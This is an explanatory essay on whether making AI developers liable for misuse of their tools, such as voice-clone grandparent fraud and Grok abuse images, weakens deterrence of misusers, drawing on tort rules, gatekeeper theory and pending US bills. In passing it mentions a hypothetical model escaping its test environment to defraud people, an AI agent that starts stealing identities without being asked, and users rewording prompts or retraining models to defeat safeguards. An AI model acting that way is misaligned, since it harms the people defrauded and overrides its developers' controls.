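# Does Holding AI Developers Liable Weaken Deterrence of the People Who Misuse AI?

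## What the claim says and which liability rules it concerns

Upstream liability is a toolmaker's legal responsibility for harm that other people do with its tool. A toolmaker is anyone who builds or supplies the tool, which for artificial intelligence (AI) means the developer of a model or the company that runs a service on top of one. The misuser is the person who uses the tool to harm someone else. Gun sellers, bars and file-sharing services have all argued about how far their responsibility extends, and AI companies now face the same question over fraud, cloned voices and fake sexual images.

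One objection to holding AI developers liable for misuse is that the people who misuse the AI escape responsibility. Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, raised it against a US Senate bill that would have held AI providers liable for their users' securities violations unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent them. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, he wrote that such a rule would "perversely have those companies regularly pick up the tab" for the people directly responsible. Others support shielding developers for different reasons. For example, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. If Solowey is right, developer liability compensates victims but leads to more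 wrongdoing. Otherwise, the case for shielding developers has to rest on something else, such as harm to innovation.

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with a voice-cloning service under a false name. He uploads a few seconds of a young woman's voice, taken from a video she posted, and types a plea for help. The service turns the text into speech in her voice. Her grandfather hears it on the telephone, believes it, and wires the fraudster $1,000,000. The service is solvent and can be located. The fraudster may still have the money, or he may have spent it.

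Most of this is realistic. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) about Speechify, a real voice-cloning company, alleges that a new user needs only an email address and that five seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. It also alleges that the only consent check, reading a script aloud, accepts a recording of any words. Testers used the service to generate the voice of a panicked grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail. Only the size of the loss is unusual. The average scam victim over 60 lost about $38,000 in 2025, though more than 12,000 victims in that age group reported losing at least $100,000.

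### Deterrence, and why an empty bank account weakens it

Economists measure the deterrent force of a penalty by its expected size, which is the chance that it falls on a person multiplied by what it costs him when it does. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, a survey of the economics of cases with several wrongdoers, give a small example. Two defendants are equally at fault for a loss of $100, each has an even chance of losing in court, and each can owe only his own half. Each therefore expects to pay $25. Now let one of them own only $20. His expected payment falls to $10, although neither the odds nor the debt has changed. In general the expected cost of a civil claim is

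p × min(D, W)

where p is the chance that the defendant has to pay, D is the damages and W is everything he owns that a court can reach. Once D passes W, raising D does nothing. A fraudster with no reachable assets faces no civil penalty whether he takes a thousand dollars or a million, and Kornhauser and Revesz draw the same conclusion for their insolvent defendant: liability gives him no reason to hold back.

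Lawyers call a person judgment-proof when nobody can make him pay damages because he is too poor, too well hidden or too far away. Poverty defeats only the civil claim, since a poor person can lose years to prison just as a rich one can. But the threat of prison also depends on the probability that it is imposed, and a false name or a foreign address can defeat prosecution as well as a civil claim. Fraudsters who can't be found are therefore a problem for both civil and criminal enforcement, whereas a fraudster's lack of money mainly prevents his victim from recovering damages.

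### What "off the hook" can mean

People who agree on the phrase may be asserting quite different things.

The claim can mean that the fraudster legally owes less. The grandfather could once sue the fraudster alone for $1,000,000, but now a court divides the loss between the fraudster and the service, so the fraudster owes only part of it. Readers can check this in the rules of the state where the case arises.

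Developer liability could also weaken deterrence if the misuser remains legally liable but nobody pursues them. Because the AI company can pay, a victim's lawyer might sue it, settle, and never sue the misuser. This is most of what worries Solowey, who expects an AI provider to be the "higher profile target" for both private plaintiffs and enforcement agencies. That prediction needs separate evidence for each group, because a plaintiff's lawyer wants a defendant who can pay, while a prosecutor who wants a conviction has less reason to care how much the defendant owns.

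A third possibility is that the user feels freer to do harm because someone else is also liable for the loss. The economic version is dilution, in which one party's expected penalty falls because others share it. The psychological version is that shared responsibility feels lighter. Neither fits the fraudster very naturally, since he means to cause the loss and probably expects to pay none of it. Both fit careless users better, such as an employee who passes on whatever an AI system produces because he assumes its maker has already filtered out anything dangerous.

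Finally, the user may become harder to catch. The service holds evidence that could identify the fraudster (the account, payment record, network address and audio), and liability can make the company more or less willing to collect and examine it. A company liable for fraud from anonymous accounts has a reason to check identities, while one liable only for what it knows has a reason not to look. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises the second concern about model creators under rules that require recklessness or a worse state of mind. Liability may also cause displacement, in which misusers move to tools whose makers no court can reach.

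Both sides of this last reading can cite the current litigation over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Plaintiffs in a class action allege that xAI sent a single report about a man who had made thousands of abuse images of his stepdaughter, attached only the innocent original photograph, and then stopped responding when investigators asked for the data that would have identified him. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* compares that allegation with xAI's own figures of 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation and at least 244 arrests in 2026.

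In the formula, a smaller legal debt lowers D, while less interest in pursuing the user and less evidence about him both lower p. A change in how free he feels may affect neither D nor p, but only his estimate of them or his conscience. One reading of the claim can therefore be true while another is false. For example, a fraudster may still owe full damages but never be pursued for them, or he may owe less than before but go to prison because the AI service kept good records.

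### The rules that decide who pays

Several of the relevant rules settle how a loss is split once a court has found more than one party responsible.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any responsible party. The grandfather can collect his $1,000,000 from the service alone, and the fraudster remains liable to him for the full sum until somebody has paid it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how harsh this can be on a rich defendant. If a victim with a $100,000 injury is 1% at fault, a company that is also 1% at fault may have to pay the remaining $99,000. Many US states apply the rule only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, most often 50% or 51%.

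Under several-only liability, which economists also call non-joint or proportionate liability, each party pays only its assigned share. The grandfather collects the service's share from the service and must recover the rest from the fraudster. If the fraudster is judgment-proof, the grandfather usually bears that loss, though Nguyen and colleagues list several statutes and model rules that spread an uncollectible share over the other parties in proportion to their fault.

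Contribution is the right of a party that has paid more than its share to recover the excess from the others. If the service pays the grandfather in full, it can sue the fraudster for the fraudster's share. The service has lawyers on staff and the account records, but it can't recover more than the fraudster owns. AI companies also write a similar right into their contracts. xAI's terms of service require users to cover the company's losses from their misuse, and in July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, the company wants the court to make him pay any legal costs it incurs from claims by his alleged victims.

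Under residual liability, the wrongdoer pays whatever he can, and the service pays only the rest. *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar rule with the example of a mass shooter, whose victims' losses soon exceed everything he owns. Under the essay's rule, the gunman pays when damages are small, and the maker or seller of the gun pays most of the damages when they are large.

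Secondary liability rules first determine whether the toolmaker is responsible at all. They cover helping with another person's wrong, inducing it or failing to stop it, and liability usually depends on what the helper knew. The service would be liable if it learned that the fraudster's account was producing scam calls and kept the account open, but not merely because its product can imitate a voice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, now takes roughly this position. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the decision as limiting liability to a business that "knows, or has reason to know" that customers will use its product unlawfully.

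### Adding a defendant or replacing one

Much of the disagreement over whether wrongdoers escape liability is about whether the toolmaker joins the misuser as a defendant or replaces him. Under a rule that replaced him, the fraudster would owe the grandfather nothing and the service would pay instead. Such a rule would plainly weaken civil deterrence of any fraudster who has money to lose.

Most of the AI proposals at issue would make developers liable alongside the people who misuse their tools. In 2024 FTC staff argued from their experience with robocalls that the agency "can be more effective by going upstream", and FTC (2024) guidance on voice cloning said that companies could be liable for releasing tools open to misuse. That year the agency also proposed a rule against impersonating individuals, under which firms that supply the "means and instrumentalities" of the fraud could be liable.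 *Who's Liable for Deepfakes?*, a note on the proposal by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes developers in its subtitle as targeted "in addition to fraudsters". The Senate bill that Solowey criticized would also have added the provider as a defendant, but he objects that in practice the provider would become the only one.

Whether developer liability weakens deterrence of the fraudster depends partly on how the law divides damages between defendants. Under joint and several liability, the grandfather gains a claim against the service, and the fraudster still owes him the full amount. Under several-only liability, each percentage point of fault that a court assigns to the service reduces what the fraudster owes. Settlements can also reduce what the fraudster pays. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a version of joint liability that protects a defendant who settles from later contribution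 claims and makes a defendant who litigates and loses cover the rest of the damages. Under that version, the grandfather could settle with the fraudster for very little and collect the rest from the service, which could not then recover anything from the fraudster. To prevent this, courts sometimes hold hearings on whether a settlement was in good faith.

### Careless design and another person's act

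A toolmaker can be liable for its own conduct or for its customer's, and critics of upstream liability usually object only to the second. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes tort liability for customer misuse but accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable for a model that escaped its test environment and began defrauding people on its own. The Consumer Federation of America bases its Speechify complaint on the first kind of liability, citing the company's choices not to check identities, to use a consent test that any recording passes, and not to screen the text.

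In the example, the grandfather could complain that the service sold a cloning tool to anonymous strangers with a safeguard that didn't work. That accuses the service of its own wrong and doesn't lessen the fraudster's. He could also complain that the service must answer for its customer's theft, and only this complaint sounds like punishing one party for another's crime. The two complaints overlap, though, because the careless design did its damage through the fraud. Under either one, he asks for the same $1,000,000, and a court may have to divide it. The law of design defects already allows for this overlap. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a manufacturer's duty of care includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse, while a user's intervening act can limit how far the manufacturer's responsibility extends.

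Generative AI makes the line harder to draw because the user and the model produce the harmful content together. A telephone company only carries a fraudster's voice, while the cloning service turns a short clip and a typed script into a new recording. The fraudster chose the words, but they fooled the grandfather because the model made them sound like his granddaughter.

That difference matters in American law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that comes from "another information content provider", defined as anyone responsible for creating the information "in whole or in part". The Consumer Federation argues that Speechify is at least partly responsible for its audio and therefore unprotected, citing a federal appeals court decision against Roommates.com, a housing site that made users state discriminatory preferences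 through drop-down menus. In its suit against Harwood, by contrast, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* reports, and says he kept rewording his requests until they got past the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, the argument "relocates responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard". Such persistence is evidence against the user, but it is also evidence that the safeguards failed when requests were reworded, so the same facts support claims against both the user and the developer.

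*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) considers what this means for legislators who want to regulate design without making developers liable for what users do. A narrow requirement is fairly safe from challenge. For example, a California law obliges operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and an operator without one has broken the law whatever its users do. A duty to monitor continually and adapt safeguards as users change their behavior is more open to challenge, since a developer can argue that the state is really penalizing it for its customers' conduct. For the cloning service, a requirement to check identities at sign-up would be fairly safe. A requirement to monitor what customers generate and cut off scammers would be more open to dispute, though it would probably have done the most to protect the grandfather.

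Co-production also leaves some of the blame with no obvious owner. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in four AI cases, one of them a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, and to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. Just over a third of them gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked for a new division. Although an employer answers for an employee's fault, the jurors often did not transfer all of the AI's share to the company. In 48 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the user's share went up. Most of that was rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage; after allowing for it, the user came out worse in 16 of 95 verdicts. The cases involved carelessness and not deliberate fraud, so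 a jury in the grandfather's case might decide differently. Still, when these jurors reassigned the AI's fault, they gave a good part of it to the user, which increased his share of the blame.

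## The case that toolmaker liability shields wrongdoers

In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." It listed this request among measures to keep state law from obstructing a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", and it argued that fifty conflicting sets of state rules would hurt American competitiveness. In a separate part, it asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams aimed at older people. It never argued that shielding developers would help the government pursue fraudsters.

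It is unclear how far the shield would reach. The White House would let states keep enforcing general fraud laws against developers as well as users, but a state attorney general who sued a voice-cloning service for fraud would be both enforcing such a law and penalizing a developer for its customer's crime. The law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear what Congress would preempt under the clause. Another firm, Proskauer (2026), expected the shield to serve a purpose similar to that of Section 230, although Section 230 concerns who counts as the publisher of online content and the White House clause concerns state penalties.

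Congress has not enacted the clause, and the framework is not binding, according to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026) reported that in June the administration offered to accept federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Unlike the clause, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Blackburn still says, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, that her bill would accomplish the framework's objectives.

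The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill in the House. It would override state law only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no shield for customers' misuse. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, now wants stronger state laws to remain in force as well. Democrats take control of the House in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so the White House clause has poor prospects there.

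### How suing the toolmaker could help the misuser

Sharing damages with an AI developer can weaken deterrence of the company that uses the AI. Suppose a brokerage with $5 million in assets uses an AI system to write letters to investors. A misleading letter would cost the investors $1,000,000, and there is a 20% chance that the brokerage sends one and has to pay. It expects to lose $200,000, so it gains by paying a lawyer $150,000 to check the letters and remove the risk. Now suppose a court would assign 40% of the fault to the developer under several-only liability, so the brokerage would pay only 60% of the damages. Its expected loss falls to $120,000, which is less than the lawyer costs, so it sends the letters unchecked. Investors are worse off unless the developer prevents the mistake.

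The example holds only if the investors can find the user and the user has money to lose. Economists have looked for this loss of care in US states that changed their joint-liability rules and in a group-liability experiment.

A rich defendant also draws the lawsuit away from the user. Solowey, in The Regulatory Review, concedes that cases cost less to run when one party is clearly liable, but borrows a test from the law professor Richard Epstein, who asks whether such savings are worth the worse incentives that come with them. If the victim can be paid without anyone finding the user, perhaps nobody will look for him, which would weaken deterrence. This matters most when the user was worth suing, and less in the grandfather's case, because he probably could not have sued the user anyway.

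Some objections are about blame more than money. The advocacy group Digital Liberty complains in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* that California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have "imputed liability" for harmful uses to developers. If a court attributes a fraud to a badly designed product, the fraudster may feel he has an excuse, and so may other people considering similar fraud. Some mock jurors in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues were willing to blame an AI system, but the experiment did not measure whether users behave worse when they can blame a machine.

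Lawful customers may also end up paying for the misusers. Suppose a voice-cloning service has a million customers, 100 of whom each commit a $1 million fraud, and the service is liable for all the losses. It owes $100 million, or $100 per customer if it spreads the cost evenly through its prices. Some lawful customers, such as audiobook narrators, will cancel over the extra $100, but it will hardly deter a fraudster who expects to make $1 million. This calculation leaves out anything the company does to prevent the frauds and reduce what it owes, and prevention is the main thing supporters expect from liability.

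### The FAIRR Act and the cheapest way to prevent harm

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Solowey's case against the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act is the fullest application of that idea to AI misuse. Democrat Mark Warner and Republican John Kennedy introduced the bill in the Senate in December 2023.

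Solowey argues that a brokerage or investment adviser using a general-purpose model can prevent securities violations at lower cost than the model's developer, because it already has a compliance team. An individual investor has no such team, but Solowey thinks the investor can still avoid violations at lower cost. The investor knows what he plans to do and can pay for advice on that one activity, whereas the developer would have to guard against "every possible permutation of securities violation." Solowey also defends the intent requirement in private securities fraud suits, which the bill would relax, arguing that rules about state of mind partly reflect who was in a position to avoid the harm.

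The point about knowledge is strong. A model developer can't see whether a customer holds inside information or which investors will read his letter, but the customer can. The comparison of costs is weaker, because Solowey sets one customer's legal bill against a provider's entire compliance program. If 100,000 customers each pay a lawyer $500, they spend $50 million in total. A provider that could prevent the same violations for $10 million would be the cheaper avoider. Which party can prevent a violation more cheaply therefore depends on the violation. The provider is probably cheaper for screening out cloned voices of chief executives, but clearly not for preventing insider trading.

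His argument also fits honest users better than dishonest ones. Legal advice helps an investor who might break the rules by accident, but a man who fakes a chief executive's voice to move a share price already knows that it is illegal. He is the cheapest avoider because he could simply not do it, giving up only the profit, but that is no reason to think the threat of a lawsuit will deter him.

The US Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) is a doubtful example of toolmaker liability shielding wrongdoers, because its liability clause covers anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model. That person would be treated as having the required state of mind for whatever the model did, and for any outcome of its use, unless he had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Written policies could be enough. Solowey reads the clause as aimed at AI providers,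 and it may well cover a company that hosts a model for customers. But a brokerage that runs a trading model also deploys it, so the brokerage could no longer defend itself by saying that no employee intended what the model did. WatersTechnology's *Fighting FAIRR* similarly describes the bill's purpose as closing a market-abuse loophole by declaring that algorithms do not have brains.

Another section would have allowed civil penalties of up to three times the usual amount for violations that involve manipulated media. The man who used the faked voice could therefore have faced a larger penalty under the FAIRR Act than without it. The remaining part of Solowey's objection is a prediction that regulators and plaintiffs would pursue the provider and neglect the user, even though the bill would have made the user easier to punish.

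Warner and Kennedy reintroduced the act in August 2026 as Senate bill 5358. PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary of the new version, describes how brokers, dealers and other market firms must test and supervise their AI, but mentions no equivalent of the 2023 liability clause.

### Gun makers, websites and the limits of aiding and abetting

Supporters of a liability shield for AI developers can point to American laws that protect toolmakers from liability for their customers' wrongs. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. In the statute, Congress called holding an industry liable for "harm that is solely caused by others" an abuse of the legal system and a burden on commerce. The exceptions include suits against a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns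 and so causes the harm. Victims can also sue over a defective gun, but if someone fired it in a deliberate crime, the crime counts under the statute as the only legal cause of the injury.

If that last rule applied to AI, the grandfather could not sue the cloning service over its useless consent check, because a criminal chose to exploit it. The rule would block claims about the service's careless design as well as claims about the customer's theft.

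Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but the users remain liable. In one case, an anonymous prankster put Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on America Online advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and furious strangers flooded him with calls. In 1997 a federal appeals court dismissed his suit against the company, while observing that the original poster remained accountable. Zeran still had a claim against the poster but didn't know whom to sue, and he complained that America Online had kept too few records for anyone to find out.

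The Supreme Court has also limited claims that a company aided someone else's wrong. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. The justices worried that under a looser rule "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse" of what they sell. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Mexican government invoked the 2005 statute's exception for knowing violations, alleging that American gun makers had helped dealers who supplied traffickers. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they did more than remain indifferent to what some dealers were doing. Cox v. Sony brought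 a similar question to the Court in copyright law, about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music.

These decisions concern what counts as helping, and the Court did not base them on any finding that suits against companies make criminals bolder. In the Istanbul case, a Turkish court had sentenced the gunman to 40 life terms before the Supreme Court heard the claim against Twitter. The decisions also fit some AI services poorly. The Court treated the social media companies as largely passive, and a service that makes the fraudulent recording itself is harder to describe that way. Neither decision stops a state court from hearing a claim that an AI company designed its product carelessly.

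### Objections that do not depend on deterrence

Many opponents of developer liability make no claim about deterrence. Dean Ball, who opposes tort liability for customers' misuse, worries mainly about innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he observes that many innovative technologies, from rocket launches to cell towers, developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, and he fears that tort liability could halt the growth that software has driven. But he doesn't think users are always to blame. He asks who should pay when an attacker hijacks an AI system in a way its user could not have foreseen, and he doubts that the software industry's long freedom from lawsuits can or should last for AI.

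He prefers a contract between the AI company and its business customer, possibly negotiated by AI systems, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist. Companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. The contract could include compensation for bystanders, but a commenter on the essay objected that the hard cases involve an injured third party who never signed anything. The grandfather is such a third party, and the fraudster would probably not have described his business honestly when the contract was drawn up.

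Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a shield on similar grounds in the US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025). To receive immunity, developers would have to disclose how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, an industry group, argues for a single national set of rules. Solowey makes the innovation argument alongside his argument about wrongdoers, quoting the economist Tyler Cowen's view that full liability for AI output "would probably bankrupt" the providers.

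Evidence about deterrence can't settle these objections, because developer liability could bankrupt useful companies even if it put every fraudster in prison. A study showing that liability slows innovation would also not show that misusers escape punishment.

### What the claim predicts

If the claim is right, court records should show victims naming users in fewer suits and recovering less from them after a toolmaker becomes liable. If Solowey is right about enforcement agencies, prosecutors should also bring fewer cases for each reported offense. If only private plaintiffs are drawn to the richer defendant, prosecutions should stay about the same.

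If toolmaker liability weakens deterrence by diluting what users owe, users with assets should take less care as the toolmaker's share of the damages grows, and users without assets should behave as before. If the cause is instead that people feel less responsible when blame is shared, they should become less careful even when they owe just as much.

The hardest test for the claim is whether total harm rises. Users might owe less and face fewer lawsuits while misuse still falls, because the toolmaker now blocks more of it or hands over better evidence. Developer liability weakens deterrence in the way that matters to victims only if misuse rises when intermediaries become liable, or falls when a law shields them.

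## The case that toolmaker liability adds a second deterrent

Supporters of developer liability argue that holding one party responsible doesn't reduce another's responsibility. In criminal law, jailing the getaway driver in a burglary doesn't shorten the sentence of the man who climbed through the window. A regulator could likewise fine a voice-cloning service whose consent check accepts any recording, and a prosecutor could still seek the full prison term for a fraudster who used it.

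Damages are harder to combine, because the grandfather lost $1,000,000 and compensation is meant to repay him only once. Depending on how the law divides the loss, money he collects from the service may reduce what the fraudster owes him. Making each of them pay him in full would avoid that, but it would leave him $1,000,000 better off than before the call, and some people would try to be defrauded. Making the service pay a civil penalty to the government is safer, because it does not reduce the fraudster's debt.

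Supporters also expect a liable service to block some fraud, which cuts the fraudster's profit even if he is never caught. Suppose each attempted scam brings in $300 on average, costs him $100 in time and expenses, and carries an expected punishment of $20. He clears $180 per attempt. If a liable service blocks 70% of attempts, his average revenue falls to $90 and he loses $30 per attempt. Even if the police and his victims pursued only the service, so that his expected punishment fell to zero, he would still lose $10. But he would profit again if he could switch to a tool that blocks nothing.

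### When a gatekeeper helps

Kraakman (1986) set out the theory behind this argument in *Gatekeepers*. He asked when the law should penalize people who are not the main wrongdoers but could prevent the wrong, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He treated their liability as a supplement to punishing the wrongdoer. A gatekeeper supplies something the wrongdoer needs, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to refuse.

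*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct is serious and practical penalties fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to act. Third, the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even when wrongdoers would rather deal with someone else. Fourth, legal rules can make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

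How well AI companies meet these conditions depends on how they supply the model. With a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. A downloadable model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run it without contacting the developer again.

### Misusers whom penalties don't reach

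Zittrain observes that the internet let individuals do substantial harm at a distance while being hard to identify, which made direct enforcement against them less effective. The US Congress still tried direct enforcement with the No Electronic Theft Act, which let prosecutors charge people who willfully shared copyrighted works online even if they made no money from it. Prosecutors received no matching increase in resources, and infringement did not return to its earlier level. A scammer abroad who uses a false name and has no savings is just as hard to deter.

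In a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers, Huang explains that when fines can't deter offenders, the state has to spend more on detecting them. Huang adds that a company already doing business with an offender can often detect him earlier and more cheaply.

This condition also limits the theory. A brokerage that uses AI to write to investors is solvent, registered and easy to find, so penalties already give it a reason to be careful. Kraakman's theory therefore offers little support for holding the developer liable for the brokerage's letters, and Solowey's objection to the FAIRR Act is strong when the customer is a firm like this.

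Penalties are weakest against people who misuse downloadable models, because these people leave the developer no account, payment record or log of requests. But the developers of these models are also the gatekeepers with the least control over misuse.

### Victims who are strangers to the product

Many companies police their customers without any legal threat because doing so is good for business. In Huang's example, an auditor that misses a fraud loses its reputation with investors and then its clients.

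The grandfather can't apply that kind of pressure to a cloning service. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability is most needed in such cases. Customers whom a product harms can leave for a competitor or demand compensation. Strangers have no such leverage, while the product's developers and users keep the benefits, so companies will spend too little on protecting strangers. Here the fraudster is the customer, and he may be happy with the service. The grandfather probably doesn't even know which company made the recording, so its reputation won't suffer much either.

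Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He argues that courts ask narrow questions under the ordinary negligence standard. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all. A strictly liable company has to consider those broader questions itself because it will pay for any harm that results. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly calls for developers to ask what would make their systems safe instead of which boxes a prosecutor will check.

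The commentary argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is persuasive when a model does something nobody asked for, but when a customer uses the model to commit fraud, the dispute is about whether the developer caused the harm. Weil's main example also involves an innocent user, who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and doesn't know that it has begun stealing people's identities. His point about leverage applies equally to fraud victims, but he doesn't show that strict liability is the right rule for a customer's crime.

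### Going around the gatekeeper

A hosted service has unusual control over its customers because it receives every request, can refuse to answer, and can close the account. Bramble (2014), writing about copyright, notes that intermediaries attract legal pressure partly because they can track and expel users who break the law, although tracking reduces those users' privacy. Kraakman described three jobs for a gatekeeper: a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns bad customers away, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over time. A hosted AI service can do all three. The cloning service could report the fraudster, refuse him an account without proof of identity, or stop him when he types a plea for bail money.

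It can't do any of them perfectly. The plea for bail money might come from a novelist recording a thriller, and the service has no access to the phone call that would show how the recording is used. Safeguards also stop working sooner against criminals than against careless users, because criminals reword their requests or open new accounts. Still, a safeguard that stops 70% of attempts can make the fraud unprofitable.

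The developer of a downloadable model can act against misuse only before release. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, but a user can retrain his copy to comply, and the developer has no account to close. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, a magazine essay in favor of liability, concedes that the case is weaker when a user makes massive changes to a model on his own computer, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI through a website or app that the developer controls. That reply works better for ordinary users than for determined fraudsters, who have the most reason to avoid those websites and apps.

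The same essay disputes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's comparison of AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. No motor maker can guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. The essay argues that consumer AI models result from thousands of product decisions, some more responsible than others. Ng's comparison fits a downloadable model fairly well but fits a hosted service badly, because a motor maker doesn't run the motor and can't see what its customer is building.

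Zittrain saw a similar problem with file sharing. The Supreme Court ruled against the software company Grokster in 2005, but people went on using similar programs, and newer ones often had no central service to shut down. He predicted that regulators would ask programmers to make software that could be recalled or changed after installation. An AI developer can keep that power by hosting its model, so strict liability for misuse might push developers to host their models instead of releasing the weights.

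### What it costs to look

The earlier example of the service with a million customers and 100 frauds of $1 million each left out prevention. Suppose identity checks and screening would cost $10 million a year and stop 60 of the frauds. A service that owes victims nothing gains only some goodwill by paying for these measures. A service liable for all the losses would avoid $60 million of them, so it pays for the measures and its total cost falls from $100 million to $50 million. The people who commit the other 40 frauds are still guilty of a crime.

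Lawful customers bear part of this burden. If the checks wrongly reject 1% of them, about 10,000 people lose the service. Huang warns that competing gatekeepers can also become too strict, since each wants to send risky customers to its rivals. Banks liable for money laundering have withdrawn from some Caribbean countries altogether. If a liable service can't tell good customers from bad ones, it has to raise everyone's price, which may drive away the good customers first.

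Huang also shows why a second deterrent may depend on the first. A company whose job is to block wrongdoers is penalized only when someone discovers a wrongdoer it missed. If the police catch fewer fraudsters, fewer of the company's failures are discovered, and it has less reason to block them. The grandfather may need investigators to find the fraudster before he can learn which service to sue. Supporters therefore can't treat developer liability as a cheap replacement for police work.

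Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into stopping wrongs, and they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to police. Dependence on fees is probably a milder problem for AI services, because one fraudster's subscription is worth far less to them than a large client is to an auditor.

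Tuch examined a proposal to make gatekeepers report suspicious clients to regulators in exchange for immunity. If the immunity is broad, a gatekeeper can report a client and then stop checking, but if it is narrow, the report may be used as evidence that the gatekeeper knew about the problem. A duty on AI services to report suspicious accounts would face the same difficulty.

### Whose conduct the bills cover

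The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closest to putting the theory into law. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over harm the systems cause them, including financial harm. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin said that lawsuits would force companies to develop their products with safety in mind.

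The bill would add the service as a possible defendant while keeping the fraudster liable. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Cloned-voice fraud is easy to foresee, so the grandfather would have a claim if he could show that the defect was a cause of his loss. The fraudster would count as a "deployer", which includes anyone who uses the system for his own purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, would be liable as if he were the developer when that misuse causes the harm.

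It is unclear how they would divide the damages. If both contributed, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which seems to combine joint and several liability with the several-only rule. The bill doesn't adopt residual liability.

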